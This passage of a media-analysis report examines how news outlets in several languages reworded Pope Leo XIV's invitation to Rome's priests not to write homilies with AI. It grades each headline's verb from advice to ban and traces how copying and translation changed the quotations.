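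Some later coverage kept the attribution. Kengor, in *Pope Leo*, a column for The American Spectator, introduced the phrase with "According to one priest" and quoted the priest's sentence nearly in full. The column was out by 13 March, when RealClearReligion's *Pope Leo* (2026) linked to it. But the column's full headline is "Pope Leo: Rely on Your Brain Rather Than AI", so a reader who saw only the headline would have taken the advice for the pope's own words.

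### How much the closed door explains

Closed meetings make this kind of error likely because the first reporters have no video or text to check a source against. Witnesses usually remember the point of a remark better than its wording, and L'Unione Sarda's three versions of one sentence show how uncertain the wording was at first. A journalist can check a doubtful quotation from Leo's public remarks against the video, but on 20 February, before the Vatican released the text, Mancini could only have asked another priest.

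The order in which the accounts appeared added to the confusion. The priest had supplied a shorter and funnier phrase before the official wording was available, so later writers could combine it with quotations from Vatican News without noticing that the two came from different kinds of source. GMX's story appears to mix the two in this way.

Reports can alter the wording of public remarks too. Mancini also quoted Leo as inviting the priests, in the public address, to "rekindle the fire" of their ministry. The official English text has "rekindle the gift of God" and, separately, a fire that "must be rekindled again and again", but not the phrase Mancini quoted. Kengor repeated that phrase and moved it into the private exchange. The change in wording is trivial, since the meaning is the same, but it occurred even though anyone could have checked the speech from the first day.

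Several changes to the AI remark also came after the transcript was public. Wilkins relied on Vatican News and still shortened "To give a true homily is to share faith" to "To give a homily is to share faith", inside quotation marks. The missing word matters because Leo was defining a true homily. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, turned the invitation into a command by quoting "Resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence" as a complete sentence. Those words are all in the official English, but NDTV left out the five before them, "Incidentally, I invite you to".

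## How English-language outlets worded the story

NDTV's clipped quotation is one of many small changes that made Leo sound firmer than he was. But few English-language outlets called his remark a ban. Of 31 that covered it, none used "ban", "forbid" or "prohibit" in a headline or opening sentence. One, the technology site The Next Web, used "ban" in the standfirst (the line under the headline) of an undated opinion piece titled *The Sacred and the Silicon Valley*.

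The 31 stories came from web searches for the pope's remark. Each outlet that wrote its own story counts once. Reprints don't count, including the many Catholic sites' reprints of Mares's story for OSV News. The Canadian broadcaster CTV News ran the same text as CP24's *Pope Leo XIV tells priests to avoid AI for sermon writing* (2026), so the two count as one.

Searches favour large sites and pages that are still online, and they miss broadcasts, printed newspapers and most social media posts. Editors sometimes change headlines after publication. Even if the 31 were a random sample of all English coverage, finding no "ban" in their headlines would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The count also gives a games site the same weight as a national broadcaster, so it shows how newsrooms worded the story but gives little indication of how many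 people read each version.

Other reports of a ban may well exist. *Pope Leo XIV Urges Priests to Shun AI for Sermons*, a summary from the news app Particle.news that was online by 5 March, mentioned that some coverage had framed the remarks as a "blanket ban", but named no outlets. The Next Web's report would fit that description, and reports in other languages might too.

### The second wave

The first reports came on 20 and 21 February. Rude Vulture's *Pope Leo Pleads With Priests To Stop Using AI* and RobotDyn's *Vatican Sounds Alarm* were online by 23 February, and The Journal had published its story by 24 February. RobotDyn cited an attendee for the claim that Leo "strongly advised against" AI. Mancini's priest had used "strong" only to describe the advice on prayer, so the emphasis had probably shifted from prayer to AI.

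The remark became news again about a week after the meeting. On 26 February, the prediction market Polymarket began a post with "JUST IN" and reported that Leo was asking priests to stop using AI for sermons. thetimes.gr embedded the post in *Pope Urges Priests to Resist Using AI for Sermons* (2026). The gaming and internet-culture site Dexerto covered the remark the same day in Busby's *Pope Leo XIV warns priests against using AI to write sermons* (2026), as did Colombia One in Moeed's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Priests Against Using AI to Write Sermons* (2026).

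The Express Tribune in Pakistan published *Pope Leo XIV asks priests to stop using AI tools like ChatGPT* (2026) the next day. Citizen Digital in Kenya ran Kimani's *'The brain needs to be used', Pope Leo warns priests* (2026), and the celebrity magazine ¡Hola! ran Loreto's *Pope Leo XIV tells priests to stop using AI for sermons* (2026). PhilSTAR Life in the Philippines followed with *Pope Leo XIV asks priests not to use AI when writing homilies* (2026) on 28 February, CP24 followed on 1 March, and Vaa on 2 March. Eleven of the 31 stories date from 25 February to 2 March, compared with seven from the first five days.

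The later stories describe the same meeting as the earlier ones, and most cite the same Vatican News report. Outlets were most likely copying one another. The Express Tribune's opening sentence matches Busby's almost word for word, but uses "such as" instead of "like" and "stating" instead of "saying". Complex's *Pope Urges Priests to Avoid Using AI to Write Sermons* reported that Leo had warned against "conflating social media with real life", which is very close to a phrase Wilkins used in Futurism.

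Wilkins may have helped to start the second wave. He placed the meeting "late last week", which dates his article to the week of 23 February, and he paired the remark with an AI system, announced on the day of the meeting, that would translate liturgical texts into up to 60 languages. Cernuzio's report doesn't mention that system, but thetimes.gr, The Next Web, Particle.news and NDTV's *'Resist The Temptation'* all do, so they had a source besides Vatican News. NDTV also reported Leo as saying that illusions on TikTok "can't replace an authentic spiritual connection". The last three words appear in Wilkins's paraphrase of the pope, but not in the transcript's passage on TikTok. NDTV may have picked up the phrase second-hand, since it credited another of its quotations to The Irish Star.

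The English editions of two Ukrainian sites ran stories that same week, RBC-Ukraine's *Pope issues stunning call to priests* and dev.ua's *Pope urges priests to "resist the temptation" to preach using AI*. Several undated stories could belong to either wave. In one of them, *Pope Leo XIV warns priests against using AI for sermons* by TNX Africa, from the publisher of Kenya's The Standard, Leo calls AI itself a temptation, whereas in the transcript the temptation is to prepare homilies with it. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Priests Against ChatGPT Sermons and TikTok Fame* also mentions the translation system, which suggests it belongs to the later wave. Gulf News ran Gajitos's *AI cannot share faith*, and The Daily Wire, an American conservative site, ran Berkemeyer's *'An Illusion'*. Digital Watch, a digital-policy news service, had the mildest headline, *Pope Leo XIV calls for responsible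 AI use in homilies*.

### The headlines and opening sentences

The table shows where each headline and opening sentence falls on the five-step wording scale, from advising (1) to banning (5). A dash means the wording contains no request to avoid AI in homilies. "By" marks the latest possible date. Long headlines are quoted in part.

| Date (2026) | Outlet | Headline | Step | Opening sentence | Step |
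|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Feb | L'Unione Sarda | "Don't use artificial intelligence to prepare homilies" | 3 | "Don't prepare homilies" | 3 |
| 20 Feb | Mancini, EWTN | "tells priests to use their brains, not AI" | 3 | AI not mentioned | – |
| 20 Feb | Cernuzio, Vatican News | "Be friends, beware of envy and the internet" | – | AI not mentioned | – |
| 21 Feb | Mares, OSV News | "tells priests not to use AI" | 3 | "urged" | 2 |
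| By 23 Feb | Rude Vulture | "Pleads With Priests To Stop Using AI" | 2 | AI not mentioned | – |
| By 23 Feb | RobotDyn | "Warns Clergy Against Using AI" | 2 | "urged" | 2 |
| By 24 Feb | The Journal | "asks priests to use their brains not AI" | 1 | "asked" | 1 |
| 25–26 Feb | RBC-Ukraine | "issues stunning call to priests" | 2 | "instructed" | 4 |
| 26 Feb | Busby, Dexerto | "warns priests against using AI" | 2 | "warned" | 2 |
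| 26 Feb | Moeed, Colombia One | "Warns Priests Against Using AI" | 2 | "Do not rely on" | 3 |
| By 26 Feb | PC Gamer | "telling off priests for using it" | 3 | remark not mentioned | – |
| 27 Feb | thetimes.gr | "Urges Priests to Resist Using AI" | 2 | "warned" | 2 |
| 27 Feb | The Express Tribune | "asks priests to stop using AI tools like ChatGPT" | 1 | "warned" | 2 |
| 27 Feb | Kimani, Citizen Digital | "warns priests against using AI" | 2 | "cautioned" | 2 |
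| 27 Feb | Loreto, ¡Hola! | "tells priests to stop using AI" | 3 | "taking on artificial intelligence" | – |
| 28 Feb | PhilSTAR Life | "asks priests not to use AI" | 1 | "told" | 3 |
| 1 March | CP24, with CTV News | "tells priests to avoid AI" | 3 | "advised against" | 1 |
| 2 March | Vaa, Samoa Observer | "says priests should stop using AI" | 1 | "urged" | 2 |
| By 5 March | Particle.news | "Urges Priests to Shun AI" | 2 | no request | – |
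| March | GMX | "implores Catholic priests not to use AI" | 2 | "urged" | 2 |
| Week of 23 Feb | Wilkins, Futurism | "Implores Priests to Stop Writing Sermons Using ChatGPT" | 2 | "request" | 1 |
| Week of 23 Feb | dev.ua | "urges priests" | 2 | "demanded" | 4 |
| Undated | Complex | "Urges Priests to Avoid Using AI" | 2 | "implored" | 2 |
| Undated | NDTV | "Urges Priests Not To Use AI" | 2 | "cautioned" | 2 |
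| Undated | Gajitos, Gulf News | "urges priests to use brains instead of AI" | 2 | "warned" | 2 |
| Undated | IBTimes UK | "Warns Priests Against ChatGPT Sermons" | 2 | "doesn't want" | 1 |
| Undated | TNX Africa | "warns priests against using AI" | 2 | "urged" | 2 |
| Undated | The Voice News Weekly | "urges priests: Use your minds, not AI" | 2 | "encouraged" | 1 |
| Undated | Berkemeyer, The Daily Wire | "Sends Defiant Message Against AI Use" | 2 | "urged" | 2 |
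| Undated | The Next Web | "The Sacred and the Silicon Valley" ("AI ban" in standfirst) | – | no request | – |
| Undated | Digital Watch | "calls for responsible AI use in homilies" | – | "warning" | 2 |

The totals are:

| Step | Headlines | Opening sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advises or asks | 4 | 5 |
| 2. Urges or warns | 18 | 14 |
| 3. Tells not to | 6 | 3 |
| 4. Instructs or demands | 0 | 2 |
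| 5. Bans or forbids | 0 | 0 |
| No request to avoid AI in homilies | 3 | 7 |

Some of the grades are judgement calls. "Telling off" is on the third step because people tell others off for things they should not have done, though it could as easily go on the second. "Says priests should stop" is on the first because "should" on its own usually expresses advice. If either moved by one step, every headline would still be graded as weaker than a ban.

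The typical headline therefore exaggerated Leo's invitation slightly, by one step. In the 23 stories where the headline and opening sentence both contain a gradable request, the two match in twelve, the headline is stronger in five, and the opening sentence is stronger in six, so headline writers weren't consistently to blame. The two strongest openings, "instructed" and "demanded", both come from the English editions of Ukrainian sites. No other outlet opened above the third step. The wording hardly got stronger later. In April, Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026) still described Leo as telling priests not to use AI.

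### Begging, scolding and warning

The wording scale does not capture how emotional a verb is. The clearest case is "implores" in Futurism's headline. To implore is to beg, which people normally do when they can't or won't give an order. The headline therefore made Leo sound more upset than the transcript does, but less like a lawmaker. Wilkins then wrote that Leo "clobbered his priests with a distinctly 21st-century request". "Request" is accurate, but "clobbered" makes the remark sound violent. By the end of the article, Wilkins called it "advice".

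Wilkins's larger exaggeration was to report that Leo had declared a chatbot could never replace a human priest. Leo was talking about preparing homilies and had said only that AI cannot share the faith. Nobody in the hall had proposed replacing priests.

PC Gamer combined the harshest and gentlest wording in a single headline. It began with Leo "on the warpath about AI again" and "telling off priests", then ended with the unnamed priest's sentence, whose verb, "invited", doesn't fit that opening. The writer was on Leo's side, joking in the standfirst about converting to Catholicism and ending the article with a list of the pope's earlier criticisms of AI. The aggressive wording was meant as praise, but it turned advice to priests facing a temptation into a reprimand for something they had already done.

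Headlines in Futurism, Rude Vulture, The Express Tribune, ¡Hola! and the Samoa Observer made a similar change by using the word "stop", which implies that priests were already taking homilies from AI. The unnamed priest had said so, but Leo had not.

Busby used a plainer verb in Dexerto, "warns", which fits reasonably well because Leo did describe a danger to the priests' minds. But Busby's short article also had Leo cautioning against reliance on technology "for spiritual guidance", which suggests a priest asking a chatbot about his own soul, whereas Leo was talking about preaching. The Express Tribune repeated the phrase in both its article and its standfirst.

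CTV News came closest to Leo's own verb, writing in its opening sentence that he reminded priests that the brain needs to be used and "advised against using AI to write ...". No other outlet in the table used "advised" for the AI remark in its opening sentence. The headline on CP24, "tells priests to avoid", is two steps stronger than "advised", the largest gap in that direction among the 31.

The rest of the CTV News story is less reliable. It called the meeting an "open dialogue", a phrase that probably comes from Cernuzio's description of the exchange as "an open and sincere one". Cernuzio meant that people spoke frankly, and he wrote later in his article that they met behind closed doors. CTV News also reported that Leo encouraged priests to spread the gospel through social media, but the TikTok passage in the transcript contains no such encouragement.

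### The one ban, tested

The Next Web's opinion piece describes Leo's remarks in terms ranging from advice to a ban. The standfirst says the piece will explain why "the Vatican's AI ban on homilies reveals more anxiety than theology". The second sentence of the text correctly says that Leo was advising the priests of his diocese, but also calls the advice an "instruction". The text later calls it a "directive", then "pastoral guidance", and finally a "papal ban". The word "ban" therefore appears in the text as well as in the standfirst, which editors often write without consulting the author.

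Opinion writers have more latitude than reporters, and an imprecise word does not necessarily invalidate an argument. Readers can test an opinion piece by replacing "ban" with "advice" and checking which of its points still hold.

The article's description of Leo's theology is accurate whether or not he banned AI-written homilies. The writer took his statement that AI will never be able to share faith as a categorical claim about what machines are, and explained that in Catholic thought a homily is "an act of presence" as well as a piece of rhetoric. Leo's claim was categorical, regardless of the request he attached to it. The point about vanity is also unaffected, since it concerns TikTok.

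The piece contrasted the Vatican's translation system with the remark about homilies and called the resulting line "oddly narrow". This charge of inconsistency holds in part. A legislator who forbids one use of a tool and buys it for another should explain where the boundary lies, but someone giving advice has less of a duty to explain, because people can work out the boundary for themselves. Leo's two reasons also partly explain the difference, because software that translates a prayer does not have to believe it, and the priest has not skipped the work of composing it. The objection would still have some force for a foreign priest who wants his own homily translated, a case Leo left open.

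The piece's historical argument depends on a ban that Leo did not issue. It contrasted the supposed ban, which it argued "feels reactive", an attempt to contain something unfamiliar, with *Inter Mirifica*, a 1960s decree of the Second Vatican Council that met new media "not with a rejection but with a call to engage wisely". Leo invited resistance to one use of a technology and gave reasons, which is also a call to engage wisely. His remarks agree with what he had written in January about guiding digital innovation rather than stopping it. The piece itself cited *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI, for the view that such systems should complement human intelligence and not replace it.

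The suspicion of "institutional self-preservation" is harder to judge. The writer suggested that the Church wanted to keep control over the making of meaning and feared a tool that could open up texts it guards. A ban would have been some evidence for this, since it would have shown the Church using its power, but Leo gave advice, which is much weaker evidence. He could still have had such a motive, but he did not mention rival sources of religious authority. He complained about priests who do too little thinking of their own, and his request would not restrict anyone's access to texts.

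The parts of the piece that hold up are mostly theology, and the parts that don't are mostly anxiety, which is the reverse of the standfirst. The piece ends with the argument that what matters is "what humans choose to give and receive", which suits an invitation better than a ban because only an invitation leaves priests the choice.

### The opposite error

Digital Watch made the opposite mistake. Its headline, about a call for "responsible AI use in homilies", implies that Leo accepted AI in homilies as long as priests were careful. This contradicts the summary below the headline, in which he "urged priests to avoid relying on AI" when preparing homilies. In the article's first sentence, Leo calls for responsible use "in religious ministry", a much wider field. Someone probably shortened this to "homilies" because homilies were the news. "Responsible use" is also a stock phrase in writing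 about AI policy.

The Next Web misreported how firmly Leo made his request, and Digital Watch's headline misreported what he asked for. The second mistake is arguably worse for a priest who reads only headlines, because he could use a chatbot every week and believe he was following the pope's advice.

Milder versions of this error were fairly common. Digital Watch warned of "excessive dependence" on AI, Gajitos of "over-reliance" and Loreto of "overrelying", which suggested that Leo approved of moderate use, though he had not said how much was too much. Others reported a concession that does not appear in the passage on AI. According to thetimes.gr, he allowed that AI may assist "in practical areas". Berkemeyer wrote that he acknowledged technology has practical functions, and IBTimes UK summed up his view of technology as a tool with the word "Fine". Leo had made such a concession in his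 January message, so these writers described his general position fairly but attached it to the wrong occasion.

### When the text corrects the headline

Readers who continue past a misleading headline can often find the correction a few lines down. To test how well this corrects their first impression, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, gave people the same articles under different headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 per cent in the past year but fallen by 10 per cent over the past decade. Some participants saw a headline about the decline, and others saw one about the rise. The misleading headline about the rise impaired memory of the article's details, but participants still expected burglaries to fall the following year. Another article set an expert's view of genetically modified food against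 a layperson's worries. Participants who saw the alarming headline for that article expected more harm than its evidence warranted.

By that standard, a reader of CP24 might remember "tells" better than "advised" and still understand, if asked, that the pope had made no rule. A reader of The Next Web would have had less chance of correcting the headline's mistake, because the text repeats it. But the participants had whole articles, whereas many people online see only the headline. The difference between "tells" and "advised" is also much smaller than the difference between rising and falling crime. The experiment makes it plausible that some readers came away believing in a ban, but it doesn't show how many, and the headline count suggests that few saw the word "ban" at all.

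### All priests, ChatGPT and the main message

The verb was not the only thing that changed. Leo was speaking to the priests of one diocese, but only two of the 31 headlines mention Rome: L'Unione Sarda's, with "Roman priests", and Vatican News's, with "Rome's priests". Seven outlets opened with "Catholic priests", which is true of the men in the hall but sounds like all of them everywhere. Most named the Diocese of Rome a sentence or two later. TNX Africa turned the audience into "church leaders", and the summary site AI Watch (2026) into "clergy and theologians", with a wrong date, 23 February, and a "clear and firm directive" to use "brains and hearts". (Leo's passage on AI does not mention hearts.)

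IBTimes UK presented the remark as meant for the widest audience. It called the remark a "direct, practical instruction", the first from a major religious leader on AI in worship, and suggested that it could change how parishes serving some 1.4 billion Catholics prepare sermons. Leo's reasons also apply to priests outside Rome, and the Vatican published them for anyone to read. It would be reasonable to infer that he thinks priests in general should write their own homilies, but not that he instructed them all to do so.

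Reporters added the name ChatGPT. Leo spoke of "artificial intelligence" and named no AI product; TikTok was the only platform he mentioned in that answer. Futurism, The Express Tribune and IBTimes UK put ChatGPT in their headlines, and Busby put it in his first sentence. Busby also wrote that Leo had warned about "bots like ChatGPT", citing Vatican News, whose report does not contain the name. The name helps readers because it suggests a machine composing the text, which is the use Leo's arguments count against most. But it also makes a general remark sound like a complaint about one company's product.

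The largest change was in emphasis. Leo XIV made the request as an aside, but every outlet in the table except Vatican News built its story around it. That is ordinary news judgement, since a pope mentioning chatbots is more newsworthy than a pope telling priests to pray. But some writers presented this emphasis as Leo's own. Gajitos put the worry about AI "at the heart of the Pope's message", and Digital Watch called the caution about homilies "central". IBTimes UK told readers that Leo was "not speaking off the cuff", because he had chosen his papal name with AI in mind. He had chosen it for that reason, but he could still make an unplanned remark about AI, and he was answering a question about something else.

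Berkemeyer changed the emphasis of the remark, describing it as one of the strongest warnings of the address and "a direct rejection of AI-generated homilies". In support, he quoted Leo as saying "No to homilies prepared with artificial intelligence", but those words come from a subheading by Cernuzio or his editor. Moeed similarly put "Do not rely on artificial intelligence" in quotation marks, though the phrase isn't in the passage. Neither writer used the word "ban", but these quotations, if taken as the pope's own words, suggest one more strongly than anything he said to the priests.

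## How the wording changed in Ukrainian, Russian, Brazilian and Japanese reports

The two strongest opening sentences in the English count, which used "instructed" and "demanded", came from the English editions of Ukrainian sites. A third Ukrainian outlet, the Kyiv news agency UNN, went further with the headline *Pope Forbids Priests from Using Artificial Intelligence for Sermon Preparation*. That story and three others discussed below were not among the 31 in the count. With all four added, one headline in 35, or about 3 per cent, uses a verb meaning "forbid". The four came from separate searches, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

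All the Ukrainian evidence comes from English editions. It shows what readers of English saw and sometimes gives clues to the Ukrainian text behind it, but it can't show how the Ukrainian press as a whole worded the story.

### A ban in the headline, line by line

UNN credited Vatican News. The table compares each part of UNN's page with the closest wording in Cernuzio's Vatican News report or, for the line on vigilance, in the official transcript.

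| Part of the page | UNN's wording | Step | Closest earlier wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Forbids Priests from Using Artificial Intelligence" | 5 | "No to homilies prepared with Artificial Intelligence" (a subheading) |
| Standfirst | "urged priests not to use artificial intelligence" | 2 | "warned against" |
| First sentence | "has demanded that priests not use artificial intelligence" | 4 | None |
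| Second paragraph | "called on priests to 'vigilance'" about AI and the internet | – | "a reality that comes to us even if we do not want it" |
| Second paragraph | warned against "the temptation to prepare sermons" | 2 | "the temptation to prepare homilies" |
| Quotation | "our intellect also needs to be trained a little" | – | "our intelligence must also be exercised a little" |
| Quotation | "Moreover, delivering a real sermon is sharing faith" | – | "to give a true homily is to share faith" |

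The last row confirms that UNN's quotation goes back to Cernuzio, because "moreover" comes from him, not from the English transcript, Leo XIV's *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026). Cernuzio's verb was "warned", which UNN repeated in its second paragraph, so his wording does not explain "demanded".

"Forbids" could have come from the "No to" in Cernuzio's subheading. Newspapers use "no to" for opposition of any kind, and a headline writer who needed a verb might have turned it into "forbids". Berkemeyer, at The Daily Wire, had already misread the subheading by quoting it as the pope's own words. But UNN did not quote it, so this is only a guess.

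Translation is a weaker explanation. The text on UNN's English page was clearly translated into another language, almost certainly Ukrainian, and back. It has "trained" where the Vatican News report has "exercised", "ministry" for "service", and "knowing and loving" for "having known and loved", which nobody copying from English would change. But the usual Ukrainian verbs for urging (*закликати*) and forbidding (*забороняти*) are no closer in meaning than the English ones, and the standfirst under the headline has "urged". Somebody probably chose a word for forbidding on purpose, either in the Ukrainian headline or when writing the English one.

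Nothing in the article supports the headline. UNN mentioned no decree, date or penalty. The call for vigilance suggests that priests will go on encountering AI, though vigilance about AI in general is compatible with a ban on one use of it. Within about a hundred words, the page refers in turn to a ban, an appeal, a demand and a warning. UNN's counter shows 5,542 views, a small audience for a news agency.

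### One source, four verbs

Several newsrooms worked from the same Vatican News report but chose different verbs. CTV News, in the text it shared with CP24, wrote that Leo "advised against" using AI. The Union of Orthodox Journalists, a Ukrainian religious news outlet, used "warns" in its spzh.eu headline, *Pope warns clergy against writing AI-based sermons*. RBC-Ukraine opened with "has instructed", and UNN used "forbids" in its headline. The four verbs range from the first step of the wording scale to the fifth, so most of the difference arose after Vatican News published the story.

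Unlike UNN's page, RBC-Ukraine's English page has a quotation about the brain that matches the English Vatican News text exactly, including the words "this capacity", so whoever prepared the page had that text. In its second paragraph, RBC-Ukraine replaced Cernuzio's "invited" (to enter into real life) and "warned" (about AI homilies) with "called on", which is a fair compromise. The page's first sentence uses "instructed", which has no counterpart in Cernuzio's report.

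The English article may still be a translation. RBC-Ukraine also publishes in Ukrainian and Russian, and an editor could have pasted the English quotation into an article translated from one of them. The Ukrainian noun *настанова* covers both guidance and instructions, so a literal translator could turn a mild original into "instructed". It is equally possible that a reporter wanted a firm verb for the first sentence. The headline, "Pope issues stunning call to priests", is more dramatic, but "call" is two steps weaker than "instructed".

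The rest of RBC-Ukraine's story has little to do with homilies. It contrasts the Vatican's warning with reports that the Pentagon was demanding AI systems without moral constraints, then turns to the technological rivalry between the United States and China. In that context, the word "instructs" makes the pope seem to be setting terms as a government or army might, although he was speaking as a bishop answering a parish priest's question.

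The Union of Orthodox Journalists published its story on 26 February, within a day of RBC-Ukraine's. The Union's story opened with a general warning about digital technologies in ministry and reported that a pastor should not let digital tools replace live communication with believers. That is a reasonable summary of what Leo said about screens across his four answers, though he did not say it in the passage on AI. The story is mild and, on the whole, closer to the tone of the meeting than most English-language coverage.

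Writers who credit Vatican News have not always used it. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva also credits it in *Pope Leo XIV Displeased That Priests Prepare Sermons Using Artificial Intelligence*, but takes two ideas from Wilkins's paraphrases in Futurism: that technology cannot replace a living priest, and that likes and followers are not a true spiritual connection. The headline describes the pope's displeasure, not a request, though it treats AI-written sermons as an established habit. In the text, Leo "urged them not to succumb to the temptation", which is closer to his own sentence than anything in UNN's first two lines.

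Nasha Niva found "a certain contradiction" between the remark and the Vatican's work on "its own" AI system for translating liturgical texts. But dev.ua identified the system as Lara, which was made by the company Translated, not the Vatican. On 25 February, a reader commented under Nasha Niva's article, in Belarusian, that only someone who reasons in a single bit could see a contradiction. The article was therefore online by that date.

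### From "request" to "demanded"

The technology site dev.ua named Futurism as its source and followed it so closely, even repeating that the meeting took place "late last week", that its change in wording is the easiest to measure. Wilkins had Leo "clobber" his priests with a "request", but dev.ua wrote that he "demanded that his priests abandon the use of artificial intelligence to generate sermons". The change from "request" to "demanded" is a move from the first step of the scale to the fourth.

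Wilkins's joke probably contributed to dev.ua's use of "demanded". The humour depends on the mismatch between "clobbered" and "request", which is hard to translate. A translator who kept the force of "clobbered" and dropped "request" would arrive at "demanded". "Abandon" also implies that the priests were already using AI, which dev.ua could have taken from "stop" in Wilkins's headline.

dev.ua's Ukrainian text may instead have had a milder verb that was translated back into English as "demanded". The quotation was certainly translated into Ukrainian and back. Wilkins had "capacity", from Vatican News, but dev.ua has "ability". Its version of the sentence about the brain is also nearly identical to UNN's, with both containing "trained a little so as not to lose this ability". This is odd, since the two sites credited different sources. *Тренувати*, "to train", is a natural Ukrainian verb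 for exercising muscles or a mind, so two translators could have arrived at the same English independently, or a writer at one site may have read the other's report.

The UNN and dev.ua reports also share the verb "demanded". If the similarities have a common cause, whether a translation program or copying, the two reports are not independent evidence that reporters understood the remark as an order. The word "ability" appears in the official English transcript, so someone using it to trace sources would wrongly conclude that both sites had consulted the Press Office's text.

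The dev.ua headline, which uses "urges" and puts Leo's phrase "resist the temptation" in quotation marks, is more careful than the article's opening. The page's web address contains the Ukrainian for "Reverend ChatGPT", which suggests that the original headline was a joke, perhaps with no verb of asking or ordering. If so, whoever wrote the English headline added "urges" and softened the story.

The address also contains a time stamp of 15:29 UTC on 25 February, and RBC-Ukraine's has one of 22:15 that evening. Futurism's article must therefore have been online by that afternoon, at least several hours before Polymarket's post of 26 February. This makes it more likely that Wilkins helped start the second wave of coverage.

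### A headline that became milder in English

Translation can weaken a headline as well as strengthen it. 112.ua's undated *Pope Leo XIV Warns Clergy Against Using AI to Write Homilies* is a rewrite of a report by another Ukrainian site, TSN.ua. Its web address contains a longer Ukrainian headline in Latin letters. In Cyrillic, with punctuation restored, that headline would read *Папа Римський застерігає священників: чому проповіді не можна писати за допомогою ШІ*, literally "The Pope warns priests: why sermons must not be written with the help of AI".

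The verb, *застерігає*, means "warns" and belongs on the second step of the wording scale. The second half is harder to place because *не можна* is impersonal and has no subject doing the forbidding. It can mean that something is impossible, that it is not allowed, or that people shouldn't do it. Ukrainian speakers use it to say that people can't smoke in a hospital and also that they shouldn't give up hope. It fits the third step best, with "tells not to", which has much the same ambiguity in English. The English headline omits the phrase and keeps only the warning.

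112.ua's text instead made the wording stronger as it went on. Leo "urged" priests in the first sentence, and two sentences later his appeal had become "This directive". The Next Web also used "directive", after describing the remark as advice and before calling it a "ban". In both cases the writer needed a noun to refer back to the remark, and "directive" sounds more official than "advice" or "request". 112.ua then compared the pope's caution with Russian elites' promotion of an "Orthodox" AI, which the World Russian People's Council had presented as a matter of "spiritual security".

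The table grades the headline and first sentence of each report. A dash again marks wording with no request about homilies.

| Outlet | Date (2026) | Source credited | Headline | Step | First sentence | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNN | 21 Feb or later | Vatican News | "Forbids" | 5 | "demanded" | 4 |
| dev.ua | 25 Feb | Futurism | "urges" | 2 | "demanded" | 4 |
| RBC-Ukraine | 25 Feb | Vatican News | "stunning call" | 2 | "instructed" | 4 |
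| spzh.eu | 26 Feb | Vatican News | "warns" | 2 | General warning about technology | – |
| 112.ua | Undated | TSN.ua | "Warns" | 2 | "urged" | 2 |
| Nasha Niva (Belarus) | By 25 Feb | Vatican News | "Displeased" | – | "expressed dissatisfaction" | – |

Four of the five Ukrainian headlines are on the second step, like most other English-language headlines, and UNN's is on the fifth. The first sentences look more distinctive, since three of the five are on the fourth step and no outlet from elsewhere in the English count opened that strongly. But there are only five English pages, two of which may be connected, and the stronger wording could come from translators as easily as from reporters.

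### Sharing, spreading and exchanging faith

Some translations kept the force of Leo's request but changed his argument about sharing the faith. In 112.ua's version, digital technologies are incapable of "disseminating genuine faith", and a sermon is "a tool for spreading faith". The Union of Orthodox Journalists had him call true preaching "an exchange of faith".

The word "spreading" weakens Leo's argument. Sharing a faith implies holding it, and Leo's point was that software has none. But a printer or broadcaster can spread a message without believing it, and software distributes text very well, so a reader of 112.ua could reasonably object that AI might spread the faith better than any priest.

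"Exchange" changes the meaning less. It keeps the idea that faith passes between people, but it suggests that the congregation gives something back during the homily, which Leo did not mention. The wording most likely changed because "share" can mean handing something out, having it in common or telling others about it. Other languages often use different verbs for these meanings, so a translator has to pick one.

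### Russian, Brazilian and Japanese coverage

Russian searches for the remark using *запретил* ("forbade") and *призвал* ("called on") found no report from February or March. They could easily have missed earlier stories, because they did not check large outlets and agencies by name and all the news results dated from May 2026 or later. Three searches for Brazilian reports, one using *proíbe* ("forbids"), also found nothing on the remark. They too could easily have missed stories, because none used *pede* ("asks") or the names of large outlets. No Japanese report from February or March was found either, though the technology site GIGAZINE covered the remark in April. These results do not show that the press in the three countries ignored the story, or how it worded it.

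Later headlines about Leo and AI do show which verbs Russian and Brazilian editors had available. None of the following stories concerns homilies.

In September, the government newspaper Российская газета used "warned" in its headline about a remark Leo made in Paris: *Папа римский Лев XIV предостерег верующих от "машинного рая"* (2026), literally "Pope Leo XIV warned believers against a 'machine paradise'". The newspaper, which credited Le Figaro, also mentioned Leo's call in May for the "disarmament of AI", using the verb *призвал* ("called for"). "Disarmament" is much stronger language than anything in the February remark, yet the writer still presented it as an appeal.

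In October, the Russian television channel Pyaty Kanal used *призвал* in the headline *Папа Римский призвал церковь и художников защитить искусство от ИИ*, "the Pope called on the Church and artists to protect art from AI" (Сатаров, 2026). In the summary on the same page, he "proposed" (*предложил*) that the Church join forces with artists and writers. The second verb is milder, a drop from the second step to the first within the same language.

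The Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo covered an address to Rome's pontifical universities in the same month. The headline, *Papa Leão XIV alerta universidades contra redução da mente a algoritmos* (Tarallo, 2026), uses *alerta*, "warns", and literally means "Pope Leo XIV warns universities against reduction of the mind to algorithms". The summary adds *exorta*, "exhorts", for his appeal to students and teachers to guard their hearts. Both verbs are on the second step. *Exorta* is also cognate with the verb in *vi esorto*, the stronger formula from Leo's prepared address on 19 February.

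The following words would be the likeliest choices for reporting the February remark, with the step each would normally take.

| Language | Word | Literal meaning | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | закликав | called on | 2 |
| Ukrainian | заборонив | forbade | 5 |
| Russian | предложил | proposed | 1 |
| Russian | призвал | called on | 2 |
| Russian | запретил | forbade | 5 |
| Portuguese | pede | asks | 1 |
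| Portuguese | exorta | exhorts | 2 |
| Portuguese | proíbe | forbids | 5 |
| Japanese | 呼びかけ | appeal | 2 |
| Japanese | 禁止 | prohibition | 5 |

Ukrainian, Russian, Portuguese and Japanese all have ordinary words for an appeal, so no translator would have to write "forbade" for lack of a milder word. Words with a wide range of meanings are harder to translate. The Russian *призвал* can describe anything from a polite public appeal to a call to arms, and in a military context it means "conscripted". The Japanese verb 求める (*motomeru*) can mean "ask for", "seek" or "demand", depending on who is speaking and to whom. An English translator who knows that a pope is addressing his priests may well choose "demand".

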